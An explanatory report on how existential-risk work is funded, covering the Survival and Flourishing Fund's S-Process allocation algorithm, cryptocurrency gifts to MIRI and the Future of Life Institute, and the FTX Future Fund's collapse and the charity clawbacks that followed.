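Ana gives her first $30,000 to the asteroid survey. Another dollar to the survey is then worth 7 to her, the same as a dollar to the policy group, so she splits her last $10,000 equally between them. Ben gives everything to the vaccine laboratory, because the value of another dollar there doesn't fall to 7 until he has spent all his money. The policy group gets the smallest grant, although it is the only applicant both evaluators like.

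Averaging the two evaluators' curves reverses this. The first dollar is now worth 5 at the survey and the laboratory, and 7 at the policy group. The policy group gets $30,000 and the others get $20,000 each, because at those amounts the next dollar is worth 4 at all three.

SFF deliberately favours projects that excite at least one evaluator. This resembles Coefficient Giving's hits-based approach, since a strange idea with a large possible benefit may appeal to only one person in six. The S-Process also allows for evaluators who may score on different scales. If one evaluator doubled all their numbers, their choices under the S-Process would stay the same, but a simple average of everyone's numbers would shift towards that evaluator's favourites.

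The algorithm's weakness is that one enthusiastic evaluator can fund a project the others think is harmful. The 2021 software didn't allow negative values, so an evaluator who considered the asteroid survey dangerous could only give it zero, the same score as an evaluator who considered it useless. The main defence against harmful grants was persuasion. At first, any evaluator could also keep a grant off SFF's public list, but couldn't stop the grant itself. The panel unanimously gave up this right, partly because not using it would have looked like an endorsement.

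Evaluators can now publicly disown a recommendation. At least two did so in 2025 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund still recommended $667,000 for the company.

### The 2025 round

SFF divided its twelve evaluators into three tracks. Six worked on the main track, three worked on the Freedom Track, looking for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and three worked on the Fairness Track, looking for ways AI could help people with little power. All twelve could recommend any eligible applicant, and many supported applicants from outside their own track. The Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million, several times the $2–4 million SFF had expected, while the Fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million.

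The program also included a simulated thirteenth evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves were an equally weighted average of the other evaluators'. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. Including it gives applicants with broad but moderate support a better chance than the policy group had in the example.

FAR.AI seems to have benefited from the average evaluator, which supplied $676,000 of its $919,000. The human evaluators together supplied the rest. The average evaluator gave MIRI nothing, and the three Freedom evaluators accounted for 97 per cent of its $1.6 million.

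AI projects received about $29 million of the total and biosecurity about $2.5 million, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The rest went to other subjects, including fertility, longevity and forecasting.

#### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, so SFF also makes speculation grants, which usually arrive within a month of approval. Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, approve these grants. SFF later subtracts the speculation grant from the amount the main round recommends. If the speculation grant was larger, the applicant keeps all of it. The Secure AI Project, for example, kept its $520,000 speculation grant when the 2025 round recommended $383,000. In all, speculation grants had already delivered $6.15 million of the money that round recommended.

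Applicants also need a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the round. More than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, though evaluators can occasionally add an applicant themselves. The speculators therefore strongly influence which projects the evaluators consider.

#### Matching pledges

Tallinn wrote in 2025 that SFF's money was becoming "ridiculously contested". That year the fund introduced matching pledges to encourage applicants to find other donors. A matching pledge pays out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere by a deadline. The recipient chooses the rate, from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted such pledges, to reflect the extra money they would have to attract.

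The announcement lists 29 matching pledges worth $8.83 million. Recipients would have to raise about $15.4 million to claim all of it. Four of them, including FAR.AI and Lightcone Infrastructure, chose a match of $0.25 per dollar raised and would have to raise $9.1 million of that total. FAR.AI needed to raise about $2.9 million to claim its $719,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a match of $3 per dollar and needed to raise only $90,000 to claim $270,000.

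These pledges don't guarantee new donors. FAR.AI had over $30 million in commitments that year and might well have raised the $2.9 million without a match. A recipient could also meet its target with a large grant from Coefficient Giving, which would bring in outside money without reducing the field's dependence on its biggest funder.

#### What more money would have bought

Because evaluators draw curves instead of naming a single amount, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can estimate how they would have spent a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates budgets larger by $5 million and by $15 million. METR would have received an extra $220,000 in the smaller scenario and $1.21 million in the larger one. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, would have received $780,000 from the first $5 million but only another $170,000 from the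 next $10 million. Other donors could use these figures without running their own competition, but the figures become less reliable as the simulated budget moves further from the one the evaluators had in mind.

### Large requests and familiar names

Some of the most detailed criticism of SFF comes from its own evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, has served in four rounds. After his first, in 2021, he advised applicants to ask for a lot of money. By default, the software drew the value of each additional dollar as a straight line from the first useful dollar to the last, so raising the maximum an applicant could use also raised the value assigned to the dollars in between. Suppose an applicant's first dollar is worth 10 and evaluators stop funding anything worth less than 5. If the applicant could use at most $200,000, it gets $100,000. If it persuades the evaluators that it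 could use $400,000, it gets $200,000, even if its plans for the first $200,000 are the same.

An evaluator can correct for this by changing the shape of the curve, but Mowshowitz thought the corrections were far from enough. He also worried that organisations would grow beyond their needs, because those that saved their money would find it harder to raise more.

He thought the process also favoured insiders. Evaluators had little time, so they relied on what they already knew about applicants or heard from people they trusted. Most of the $9.6 million in that round went to organisations with explicit links to effective altruism, although SFF has no formal connection to the movement. An evaluator with a conflict of interest could not fund the applicant concerned, but this restriction mattered less than it would in a vote, because one other enthusiastic evaluator was enough to get the applicant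 funded.

The 2025 round had similar overlaps. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was a main-track evaluator, and MIRI received one of the largest recommendations, though almost all of it came from another track. Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped develop the S-Process software, was recommended for $1.3 million. Neither case shows favouritism, but an applicant the evaluators didn't know would have had to work harder to get their attention for an equally good project.

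The choice between applicants has become more important since 2021, when Mowshowitz believed that any evaluator given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it because there were too few good projects. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, he found many more opportunities, and in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) he wrote that he could have recommended vastly more funding than the round had to give. Evaluators with plenty of money mainly have to reject bad projects, but when money is scarce, a careless comparison can also take funding from a better project.

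### Time pressure and limits on eligibility

About 200 applications reached the evaluators in 2026, compared with about 120 the year before. The organisers had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by Zach, one of the 2026 evaluators, says the required tasks took much longer. He thinks he read no application in full, and says evaluators often relied on AI-written summaries. He also complained that the software was faulty, that decisions came five months after the deadline, and that no one was responsible for following an applicant from year to year.

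Ethan, who runs the company that organises the rounds, replied that evaluators had to skim every application but form opinions on only 50. Even so, 30 hours across 50 applications is only 36 minutes each, and any meetings would reduce that further. He defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would attract more low-effort proposals. He also noted that speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May, so some applicants did not have to wait for the main round.

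Zach thought evaluators also paid too little attention to other funders. If Good Ventures would have covered a group's whole budget and SFF gives that group $500,000, Good Ventures can give $500,000 less, so SFF's grant mostly saves Moskovitz and Tuna money. The $500,000 would do more for a good project that Good Ventures will not support.

The organisers also impose limits. In 2026 they introduced eligibility rules partly intended to stop "advocacy" projects from taking a large share of the money. Zach found the rules confusing and thought they could cause SFF to miss good grants. Another evaluator agreed with his criticisms but was holding back a separate concern because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled its policy in September. A rule that excludes a type of work overrides the evaluators, however highly they value that work, though Tallinn is entitled to decide what his money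 supports.

Zach still thought SFF did much more good than harm, and guessed that its grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Mowshowitz considered the specific complaints valid but was more positive overall.

### Many evaluators, one donor

Like regranting, the S-Process diversifies judgement but not the source of the money, so the 2025 round had an effective number of funders of exactly 1. With twelve evaluators, one person's blind spot is less likely to leave a project unfunded. MIRI's grant shows how much a few supporters can do for an applicant that most of the panel would have funded less generously.

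Tallinn also has considerable control over how much influence each evaluator has. He chooses the evaluators, decides how much to trust each one and sets the final total. In 2021 the largest amount directed by any evaluator was about twice the smallest. In 2025 the Freedom evaluators directed an average of $4.7 million each, almost eight times the Fairness evaluators' average of $0.6 million. Some of this gap may reflect how many projects the Fairness evaluators wanted to fund, but Tallinn's curves could narrow or widen it. The FTX Future Fund's regrantors, by contrast, had their own budgets.

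Applicants turned down by Coefficient Giving can still seek funding from SFF, but SFF is a much smaller funder. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed about twelve times as much to AI safety as SFF recommended for AI projects.

Lightcone Infrastructure launched a platform in 2026 that uses the S-Process with several funders at once. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If Tallinn has $10 million to give and Moskovitz has $5 million, and both want to fund a $150,000 project in full, Tallinn pays $100,000 and Moskovitz $50,000. If one of them leaves, the other can immediately see which projects have lost funding and how much replacing it would cost.

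Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that others gave as much. The other expected funders included Moskovitz, two anonymous donors and two grantmaking funds. The provisional amounts total about $24.3 million. Tallinn's share is 41 per cent, and the effective number of funders is about 4. According to Lightcone Commons, the platform had decided its first grants by November. Its evaluators differ less from SFF's than its funders do, since Mowshowitz and Soares had both served on SFF's 2025 panel.

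## Gifts made in cryptocurrency

Jaan Tallinn tied his yearly pledge to the price of the cryptocurrency ether, and other donors have given coins directly. Cryptocurrency prices can multiply or collapse within a year. Gifts of cryptocurrency transformed the finances of two institutes in 2021. MIRI sold one gift for $15.6 million, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received coins worth about $665 million on paper.

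### Why coin holders became donors

Many cryptocurrency holders became rich suddenly. Bitcoin rose from $1,000 to nearly $20,000 during 2017 (Roberts, 2018, *Bitcoin Charity Donations Soared 10-Fold Last Year, Fidelity Says*).

American tax law also makes it cheaper to give a coin than to sell it and give the cash. Suppose a donor bought a coin for $1,000, held it for over a year and could now sell it for $20,000. At the top federal capital gains rate of 20 per cent, the donor would owe $3,800 on the $19,000 profit, leaving $16,200 for charity. If the donor gives the coin itself, they avoid that tax, the charity gets $20,000, and the donor can generally deduct the full amount.

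Tax relief can't explain all of these gifts, since the largest cryptocurrency gift MIRI received in 2017, $1.01 million in ether, came from outside the United States, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). Cryptocurrency giving also began before that year's boom. In 2013 Jed McCaleb gave MIRI one donation in Ripple that made up a third of its contributions for the year.

Personal connections probably mattered as well, because the same small group keeps appearing. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists 12 donors who have each given at least $500,000. Five of them made money in cryptocurrency, and four of those invested in or helped create Ethereum, the network that uses ether. A crash in cryptocurrency prices could make all four poorer at the same time, as well as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune came from running a cryptocurrency exchange.

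### MIRI's good and bad years

MIRI's 2017 fundraiser brought in $2,504,625, 66 per cent of it in cryptocurrency, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). The largest gift was about $764,000 in ether from Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's inventor. A group of professional poker players, also giving in cryptocurrency, matched $300,000 of other people's donations.

Coin prices then fell, and the next fundraiser raised $951,817, about 6 per cent of it in cryptocurrency (MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019)). Cryptocurrency gifts dropped from about $1.65 million to $57,000, while other donations rose slightly, from about $850,000 to $895,000. Some donors had just changed how they paid. A poker players' drive matched another $229,000 for MIRI in 2018, most of which must have been ordinary money because the sum is four times the cryptocurrency total.

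More than half of the $57,000 came from an experiment with a matching formula that Buterin had helped design. Most matching schemes reward the total amount donated, but this one gave heavy weight to the number of donors. MIRI attracted 64 donations and received 91 per cent of the matching money. The sums were tiny compared with one large gift from a single investor.

MIRI received two large gifts in cryptocurrency in 2021. An anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of the MakerDAO project, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Vitalik Buterin gave 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159. The gifts totaled about $20 million, compared with the roughly $7.7 million that Open Philanthropy had granted MIRI in 2020, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*.

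The MKR donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. The yearly allowance covered between a third and just under half of MIRI's costs, which ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million between 2019 and 2023.

The cap guaranteed that some money would last, but it probably did little to limit MIRI's spending. MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2023* (2024) shows that the institute held $12.2 million without donor restrictions at the end of 2022, enough for over two years at that year's rate of spending. It could have spent much faster but chose not to because it was scaling back research that it thought was going too slowly. The cap would have mattered more if MIRI had wanted to expand in 2021.

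Selling the tokens may have done more for MIRI's stability. By the end of 2022, MIRI held only about $127,000 of its $23.8 million in assets as cryptocurrency, so that year's fall in coin prices had little effect on its budget.

MIRI ran no fundraiser for six years. In 2024 it received $173,568 in contributions and spent $6.5 million, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*. During those six years it moved from technical research to warning the public and governments about AI, without having to persuade donors to pay for the change first. The disadvantage was that it could not tell how many of its earlier funders would back the new work (MIRI, 2024).

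MIRI sought $6 million in its December 2025 fundraiser and raised $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI blamed part of the shortfall on weak cryptocurrency markets. Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor, probably an Ethereum investor judging by MIRI's list of top contributors, gave $2.9 million. Moskovitz, already the field's largest funder, supplied about 61 per cent of the money from the fundraiser and the two later gifts.

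### Why paper value and proceeds differ

The paper value of a gift is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, but that price may apply only to a small sale. Selling a large amount of an obscure token can drive its price down before the sale is complete, so the recipient may receive less than the paper value. For a widely traded coin such as ether, the difference is slight.

Many obscure tokens trade through automated pools. A common kind, the constant-product pool, holds two assets and sets the price so that the product of the two amounts stays the same. For example, if a pool holds $10 million and 10 million tokens, the price is $1 per token and the product is 100 trillion.

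Someone now sells the pool another 10 million tokens, nominally worth $10 million. The pool then has 20 million tokens, so its dollar balance must fall to 100 trillion ÷ 20 million = $5 million. The seller receives the other $5 million, half the nominal value, and the price falls to 25 cents. The table gives the results for other amounts, ignoring fees.

| Paper value of tokens sold | Proceeds | Share of paper value | Price afterwards |
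|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.91 million | 91% | 83 cents |
| $10 million | $5 million | 50% | 25 cents |
| $100 million | $9.1 million | 9% | 0.8 cents |
| $665 million | $9.9 million | 1.5% | 0.02 cents |

No seller can take out more than the $10 million in the pool. If new buyers restore the pool to its starting point after each sale, ten separate sales of $1 million bring in $9.1 million, compared with $5 million for selling everything at once. But if the price falls between sales, the later ones bring in less.

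### Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

Shiba Inu is a "meme coin", a token that began more or less as a joke. Its creators had sent Buterin a large share of the supply without his asking. In May 2021 he gave some of the tokens to FLI and some to an Indian Covid relief fund. Ben Caselin, an analyst at a cryptocurrency exchange, told Fortune (2021) that Buterin "was expected not to sell because he doesn't need the money". The price had therefore depended partly on the belief that his tokens would stay off the market.

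FLI's share was worth $665.8 million on paper, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. Reports usually put the proceeds at about $500 million, but they differ on who received that amount. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws Support From Future of Life Institute* (2026) gives that figure for FLI and the Indian fund together.

Tax data suggest that FLI alone received more than $500 million. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. Charities generally record donated tokens at their value when received and book a loss if they later sell them for less. Subtracting the loss from the tokens' paper value leaves about $542 million, which is consistent with FLI's year-end net assets of $537.1 million. If part of the loss came from other investments, the tokens brought in even more. The $500 million figure is therefore reasonable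 but slightly low for FLI alone, and too low for the two recipients combined.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) realised about 81 per cent of the gift's paper value, far more than it could have got by selling through one small liquidity pool. The proceeds were over 50 times what Elon Musk had given FLI in 2015.

### Where the money went

FLI's balance sheet gives a misleading impression of what happened next. The table combines its tax data with its later accounts.

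| Year | Received from the Lightcone Foundation ($ million) | Grants made ($ million) | Total spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | 13.4 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0 | 372.7 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 26.7 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

The first grants by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) after the gift included $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sponsors donor-advised funds, according to Intellispect's *Future of Life Institute*. FLI's *2023 financial statement* shows that it lost $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, more than it had lost on asset sales the year before. Together, the two losses equal 41 per cent of the gift's paper value.

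Most of the money that left FLI in 2022 went out as grants, and at least half of the grant money went to organizations FLI was establishing. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* reports that FLI gave $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora's list does not show where the other $185 million in grants went. The Lightcone Foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped develop the S-Process.

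Tax returns republished by Siviq show that the same four people, including Tallinn, sat on the boards of both new foundations in 2022, and that all four were also officers or directors of FLI. Lightcone put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and ended the year with $147.7 million.

Lightcone has since sent $70.5 million back to FLI. According to the auditors' notes in Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, one donor supplied 99 per cent of FLI's revenue in 2025, and $45.2 million came from Lightcone. FLI appears to depend almost entirely on an outside foundation, but that foundation holds money FLI gave it. Anyone adding up what each organisation received could count the same dollar three times: when Buterin gave it, when FLI passed it to Lightcone and when Lightcone returned it.

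FLI has funded a wide range of causes. Kindora lists $1.5 million for an association that promotes safe and ethical AI, $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study AI's effect on global risk, and about $620,000 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war. Another $1.1 million went to a project to conserve biodiversity.

The reserve also lets FLI turn donors away. It refuses money from governments, big technology companies and firms trying to build artificial general intelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. It could easily afford to refuse this money in 2024, when individual and new donors gave it $85,000, about half of 1 per cent of what it spent.

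### The dispute in 2026

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI's political work. He had expected FLI to get only $10–25 million for the tokens, roughly what a quick sale into a pool holding that many dollars should raise. He supported some of FLI's recent moves but no longer agreed with its turn towards large-scale political action. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, he was responding to online claims about his role and pointed out that donating had not involved him in FLI's policy decisions.

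Buterin objected partly because, MEXC reports, he worried that politically enforced biosafety restrictions could eventually lead to a ban on open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. He favours "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, which means speeding up technologies that protect people. His examples include secure computer hardware and systems that detect pandemics early.

FLI calls Buterin's gift "unconditional" and states that he has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". It believes the money protects its independence, including its freedom to disagree with him.

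FLI was already doing some political work in 2021, when it employed a director of US and international policy and one of its first three grants after the gift paid for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act. This work has since grown considerably. FLI's spending on marketing and communications rose from less than $1 million in 2023 to $5.8 million in 2025, according to its accounts. That was 13 per cent of its spending in 2025, but some of its grants also pay for advocacy, so the accounts do not show its total political spending.

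### What a donor can still control

Buterin can criticise FLI, give it nothing more and fund people who prefer his approach, but he can't take back the money or veto how FLI spends it. The 2025 audit found no donor restrictions on FLI's assets. Lightcone's 2022 tax return classes its $147.7 million as restricted, but Lightcone's donor was FLI, so that restriction gives Buterin no say either.

Vitalik Buterin had more choices before he made his gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). A donor can limit a gift to a stated purpose, pay in instalments, or set conditions, as Warren Buffett did for the nuclear fuel bank. Buterin could also have let FLI spend the first $25 million freely and sent anything above that to a donor-advised fund, where he would have kept advisory privileges. But a donor who expects a gift to bring in $10–25 million has little reason to negotiate terms for half a billion,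 and a delay could have been expensive because the price was moving so fast.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. The MKR donor controlled when MIRI could spend the money but left the purpose open. By 2025, when the last $5.6 million became available, MIRI was spending more than twice as much on outreach as on research. Limiting the gift to technical research would have kept it from funding outreach, but also tied the money to work that MIRI no longer believed could prevent a disaster.

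## The FTX Future Fund

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, it owed its customers billions of dollars. Creditors can sometimes reclaim a bankrupt donor's gifts, and FTX's new managers set out to recover what it had given to charity. Much of that money had gone to existential-risk work through the FTX Future Fund, which was then less than nine months old.

### From launch to collapse

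The FTX Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022, planning to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, who had decided at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it away. His colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made large contributions. Nick Beckstead, who had previously made grants at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. Avital Balwit joined later.

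By 30 June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. MacArthur's last nuclear programme cost about the same over eight years. By September the Future Fund had pledged more than $160 million.

Only part of this money went to existential-risk research. The largest category in the fund's June report was effective altruism, at $34 million, including about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. Biological risks and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million and AI received $20 million, together 38 per cent of the total. Another $15 million went to Longview Philanthropy to regrant, partly for work on nuclear weapons policy. The total also includes investments, such as $10 million in HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine.

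In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the exchange could not pay them. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at Alameda Research, his trading firm, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The fund's staff, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned in a public letter. They wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that paid for their grants, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dates the resignation to 10 November. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, gives 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Time zones may explain the difference.

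### Testing ways to give money away

The fund's main goal for 2022 was to find methods that could distribute very large sums. Its June report compares three of them.

| Method | Grants and investments | Total ($ million) | Average | Staff's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | $185,000 | The most exciting of the three |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | $390,000 | Fine, but too slow |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | 73 | $2.9 million | About as good as expected |

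The FTX Future Fund began its regranting programme with 21 people and planned to give each a budget of $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. In April it expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000, and set aside over $100 million for them. Regrantors found the projects and dealt with the recipients. Staff screened each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours.

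The fund's speed sometimes mattered. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended a $175,000 grant for him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved it within a day, and Leach turned down an offer from a law firm.

According to the FTX Future Fund's June report, staff would not have known about most of the regranted projects without the regrantors, and they spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on the open call. But they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, on their own judgement. The regrantors seem to have helped the fund find more projects more than they changed the kinds of projects it would support. Their pay encouraged this, because it depended partly on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started. It also rose with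 the amount they gave away.

The fund spread its decisions less widely than the number of regrantors suggests. More than half of them had made no grants by mid-June, and 11 large grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. The fund also kept the regrantors' names secret. Readers who defended this policy thought publicity would bring flattery and applications tailored to each regrantor's known opinions. But secrecy made it hard for researchers without connections to find a regrantor to approach.

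The Future Fund's open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4 per cent. Staff had hoped that technology entrepreneurs would start new projects, but most of the promising applications came from effective altruists or people already working on the subject. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the fund wanted projects that could start small and grow once they showed results.

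The call took staff about twice as long as they had hoped, and they spent much of that time on borderline cases. The June report suggests a way to run it with less staff time. First reviewers gave a fifth of the applications at least six out of ten, and the fund accepted 18 per cent of those, or roughly 61 projects. It could have rejected the other four-fifths immediately and lost only about eight of its 69 grants.

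One reader objected that three weeks was too short for anyone with a full-time job outside the field to plan a new organisation. Another, who was already connected to effective altruism, heard of the fund only in mid-April, after the deadline. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a longer, better advertised call would attract newcomers.

The fund planned to try prizes next. It had already paid for some that other groups ran, including $900,000 for blog writing and $100,000 for criticism of effective altruism, and by June it had drafted its own. It collapsed before publishing any results from them or the systematic review of regranting it had planned for October. The only assessment left is the staff's opinion of their own methods after four months, when most of the projects had barely begun.

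### Promises the fund could not keep

A person familiar with the fund told Bloomberg News that about $90 million of its promised grants would never reach the recipients. That is more than half of the $160 million the fund had pledged by September.

Universities were among those that lost out. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million in total for university-linked projects. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, expecting $158,000 from the fund to cover his fees and living costs. He had received none of it when FTX failed. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source, and he left the next day.

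Recipients whose money had arrived did not know whether they could keep it. 1Day Sooner, a pandemic-preparedness charity, stopped plans to spend $350,000 it had received in August. It had already spent an earlier $25,000.

Nobody appears to have counted how many projects closed. A count would be difficult because many recipients were individuals, whose projects could end without an organisation closing. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change their career plans. That is less than 1 per cent of the $90 million, but it excludes Open Philanthropy's grants to affected organisations, which it recorded separately.

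### How a clawback works

In a clawback, a bankrupt company's estate recovers money that the company gave away before it failed. The fraudulent-transfer provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* can apply to gifts made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing. For FTX, that period began in November 2020, well before the Future Fund existed, and state laws can reach back further. Some early reports warned grantees about a rule on payments made in the last 90 days, but that rule is less important for gifts because it mostly concerns companies that repay a favoured creditor shortly before failing.

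The estate can undo a transfer on grounds of actual or constructive fraud. Actual fraud means the company moved money with intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Constructive fraud requires no bad intent, but the estate has to show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money and that it was insolvent at the time, or in similar financial trouble. Unlike an ordinary purchase, a gift usually doesn't give the company reasonably equivalent value.

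American law protects some charitable gifts from claims of constructive fraud, typically those worth up to 15 per cent of the donor's income for the year. But this protection covers only gifts from a "natural person", so it does not help a charity that received money from an FTX company.

Recipients who knew nothing about the fraud can still have to repay the money, because the good-faith defence protects them only to the extent that they gave value in return. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* gives the example of someone who innocently pays $300,000 for a house worth $1 million. The estate can undo the sale, but the buyer has a claim on the house for the $300,000. A charity that received $300,000 as a gift paid nothing, so it has no such claim. Some grantees thought they could argue that doing the work FTX wanted counted as value, but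 few had the money to test this in court.

The estate can also pursue people who received the money second-hand, under a provision published by FindLaw. These recipients have a stronger defence, because they can keep the money if they gave value for it, acted in good faith and did not know that the original transfer could be challenged.

Suppose an FTX company gives a foundation $1 million, the foundation grants $400,000 to a charity, and the charity pays a researcher a $100,000 salary. FTX's bankruptcy estate can demand the $1 million from the foundation or pursue the charity for its $400,000, because neither gave anything in exchange. The researcher worked for the salary and can keep it if they knew of no problem with the money. The estate cannot collect the same money twice, but the charity may owe the full $400,000 even though it has already spent $100,000 on wages.

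### What the charities paid back

The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, two charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects. Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that it had agreed to pay the estate $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid $22.54 million and the British one about $4.25 million.

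In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter on a post by Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, thought the charity probably had no workable defence for the 2022 gifts but a good one for the older money. Most of that money had arrived more than four years before the bankruptcy, when it was much less clear that Alameda was insolvent.

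Effective Ventures paid partly with unspent FTX money and partly with funds whose original donor had agreed to this use. Habryka guessed that the donor was Open Philanthropy. If so, some money from the field's largest remaining funder went to FTX's creditors.

FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. Its lawyers started with the largest and decided that the smallest were not worth pursuing, according to a court-appointed examiner's report that Open Philanthropy quoted in 2024. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. Effective Ventures supplied 38 per cent of that total if it includes the group's payment, as the dates suggest. Many of the other payments were probably unrelated to existential risk, since the total covers gifts from every part of FTX. Stanford University also agreed to return all its FTX gifts, which it had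 used largely for pandemic research. The estate put them at about $5.5 million, according to Pollard (2023).

The FTX estate took some recipients to court. In May 2024 it sued the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, along with Lightcone Infrastructure and the FTX Foundation, as PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) records. That October it settled with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and FTX's former bank for about $21 million combined. The bank's share was $12.77 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024), which leaves about $8 million as the community foundation's share.

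The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to bring new claims. That deadline passed in November 2024, so American grantees that had neither been sued nor agreed to extend it are probably safe. Grantees in other countries may have to wait longer, although the estate would have little reason to hire foreign lawyers over a small grant.

In July 2025 the FTX estate dropped six lawsuits over $28.75 million in political donations (Law360, *FTX Trading Ltd*). But it kept fighting over a $650,000 bonus that Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee who had worked on FTX's giving, wanted to send to 1Day Sooner. In January 2026 a judge ruled that the FTX Recovery Trust, which now collects money for creditors, had no credible basis for its objection (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group*, 2026). The judge thought the trust's efforts had harmed everyone involved,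 and the trust faced sanctions (Sullivan, *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss*, 2026). It appealed two days later (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay*, 2026).

The clawbacks made little difference to FTX's creditors. The $70 million from charities was about 0.4 per cent of the estate's roughly $16 billion repayment plan, which forecast that ordinary creditors would get back more than their holdings were worth when FTX failed. But Effective Ventures settled before it could count on that outcome, and the estate's managers had a duty to recover what they reasonably could.

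### Should anyone have seen it coming?

The best evidence of early warnings concerns Bankman-Fried's character. Many of Alameda's first employees left together in 2018, within months of its founding. After the collapse, several self-described former employees discussed the split in comments under the resignation letter. One accused Bankman-Fried of taking sole legal ownership of a company he had agreed to share. This person remembered telling a handful of people at the time that he belonged in jail, but thought they had probably taken it as exaggeration. Another had many complaints about him but denied that anyone had organised a cover-up.

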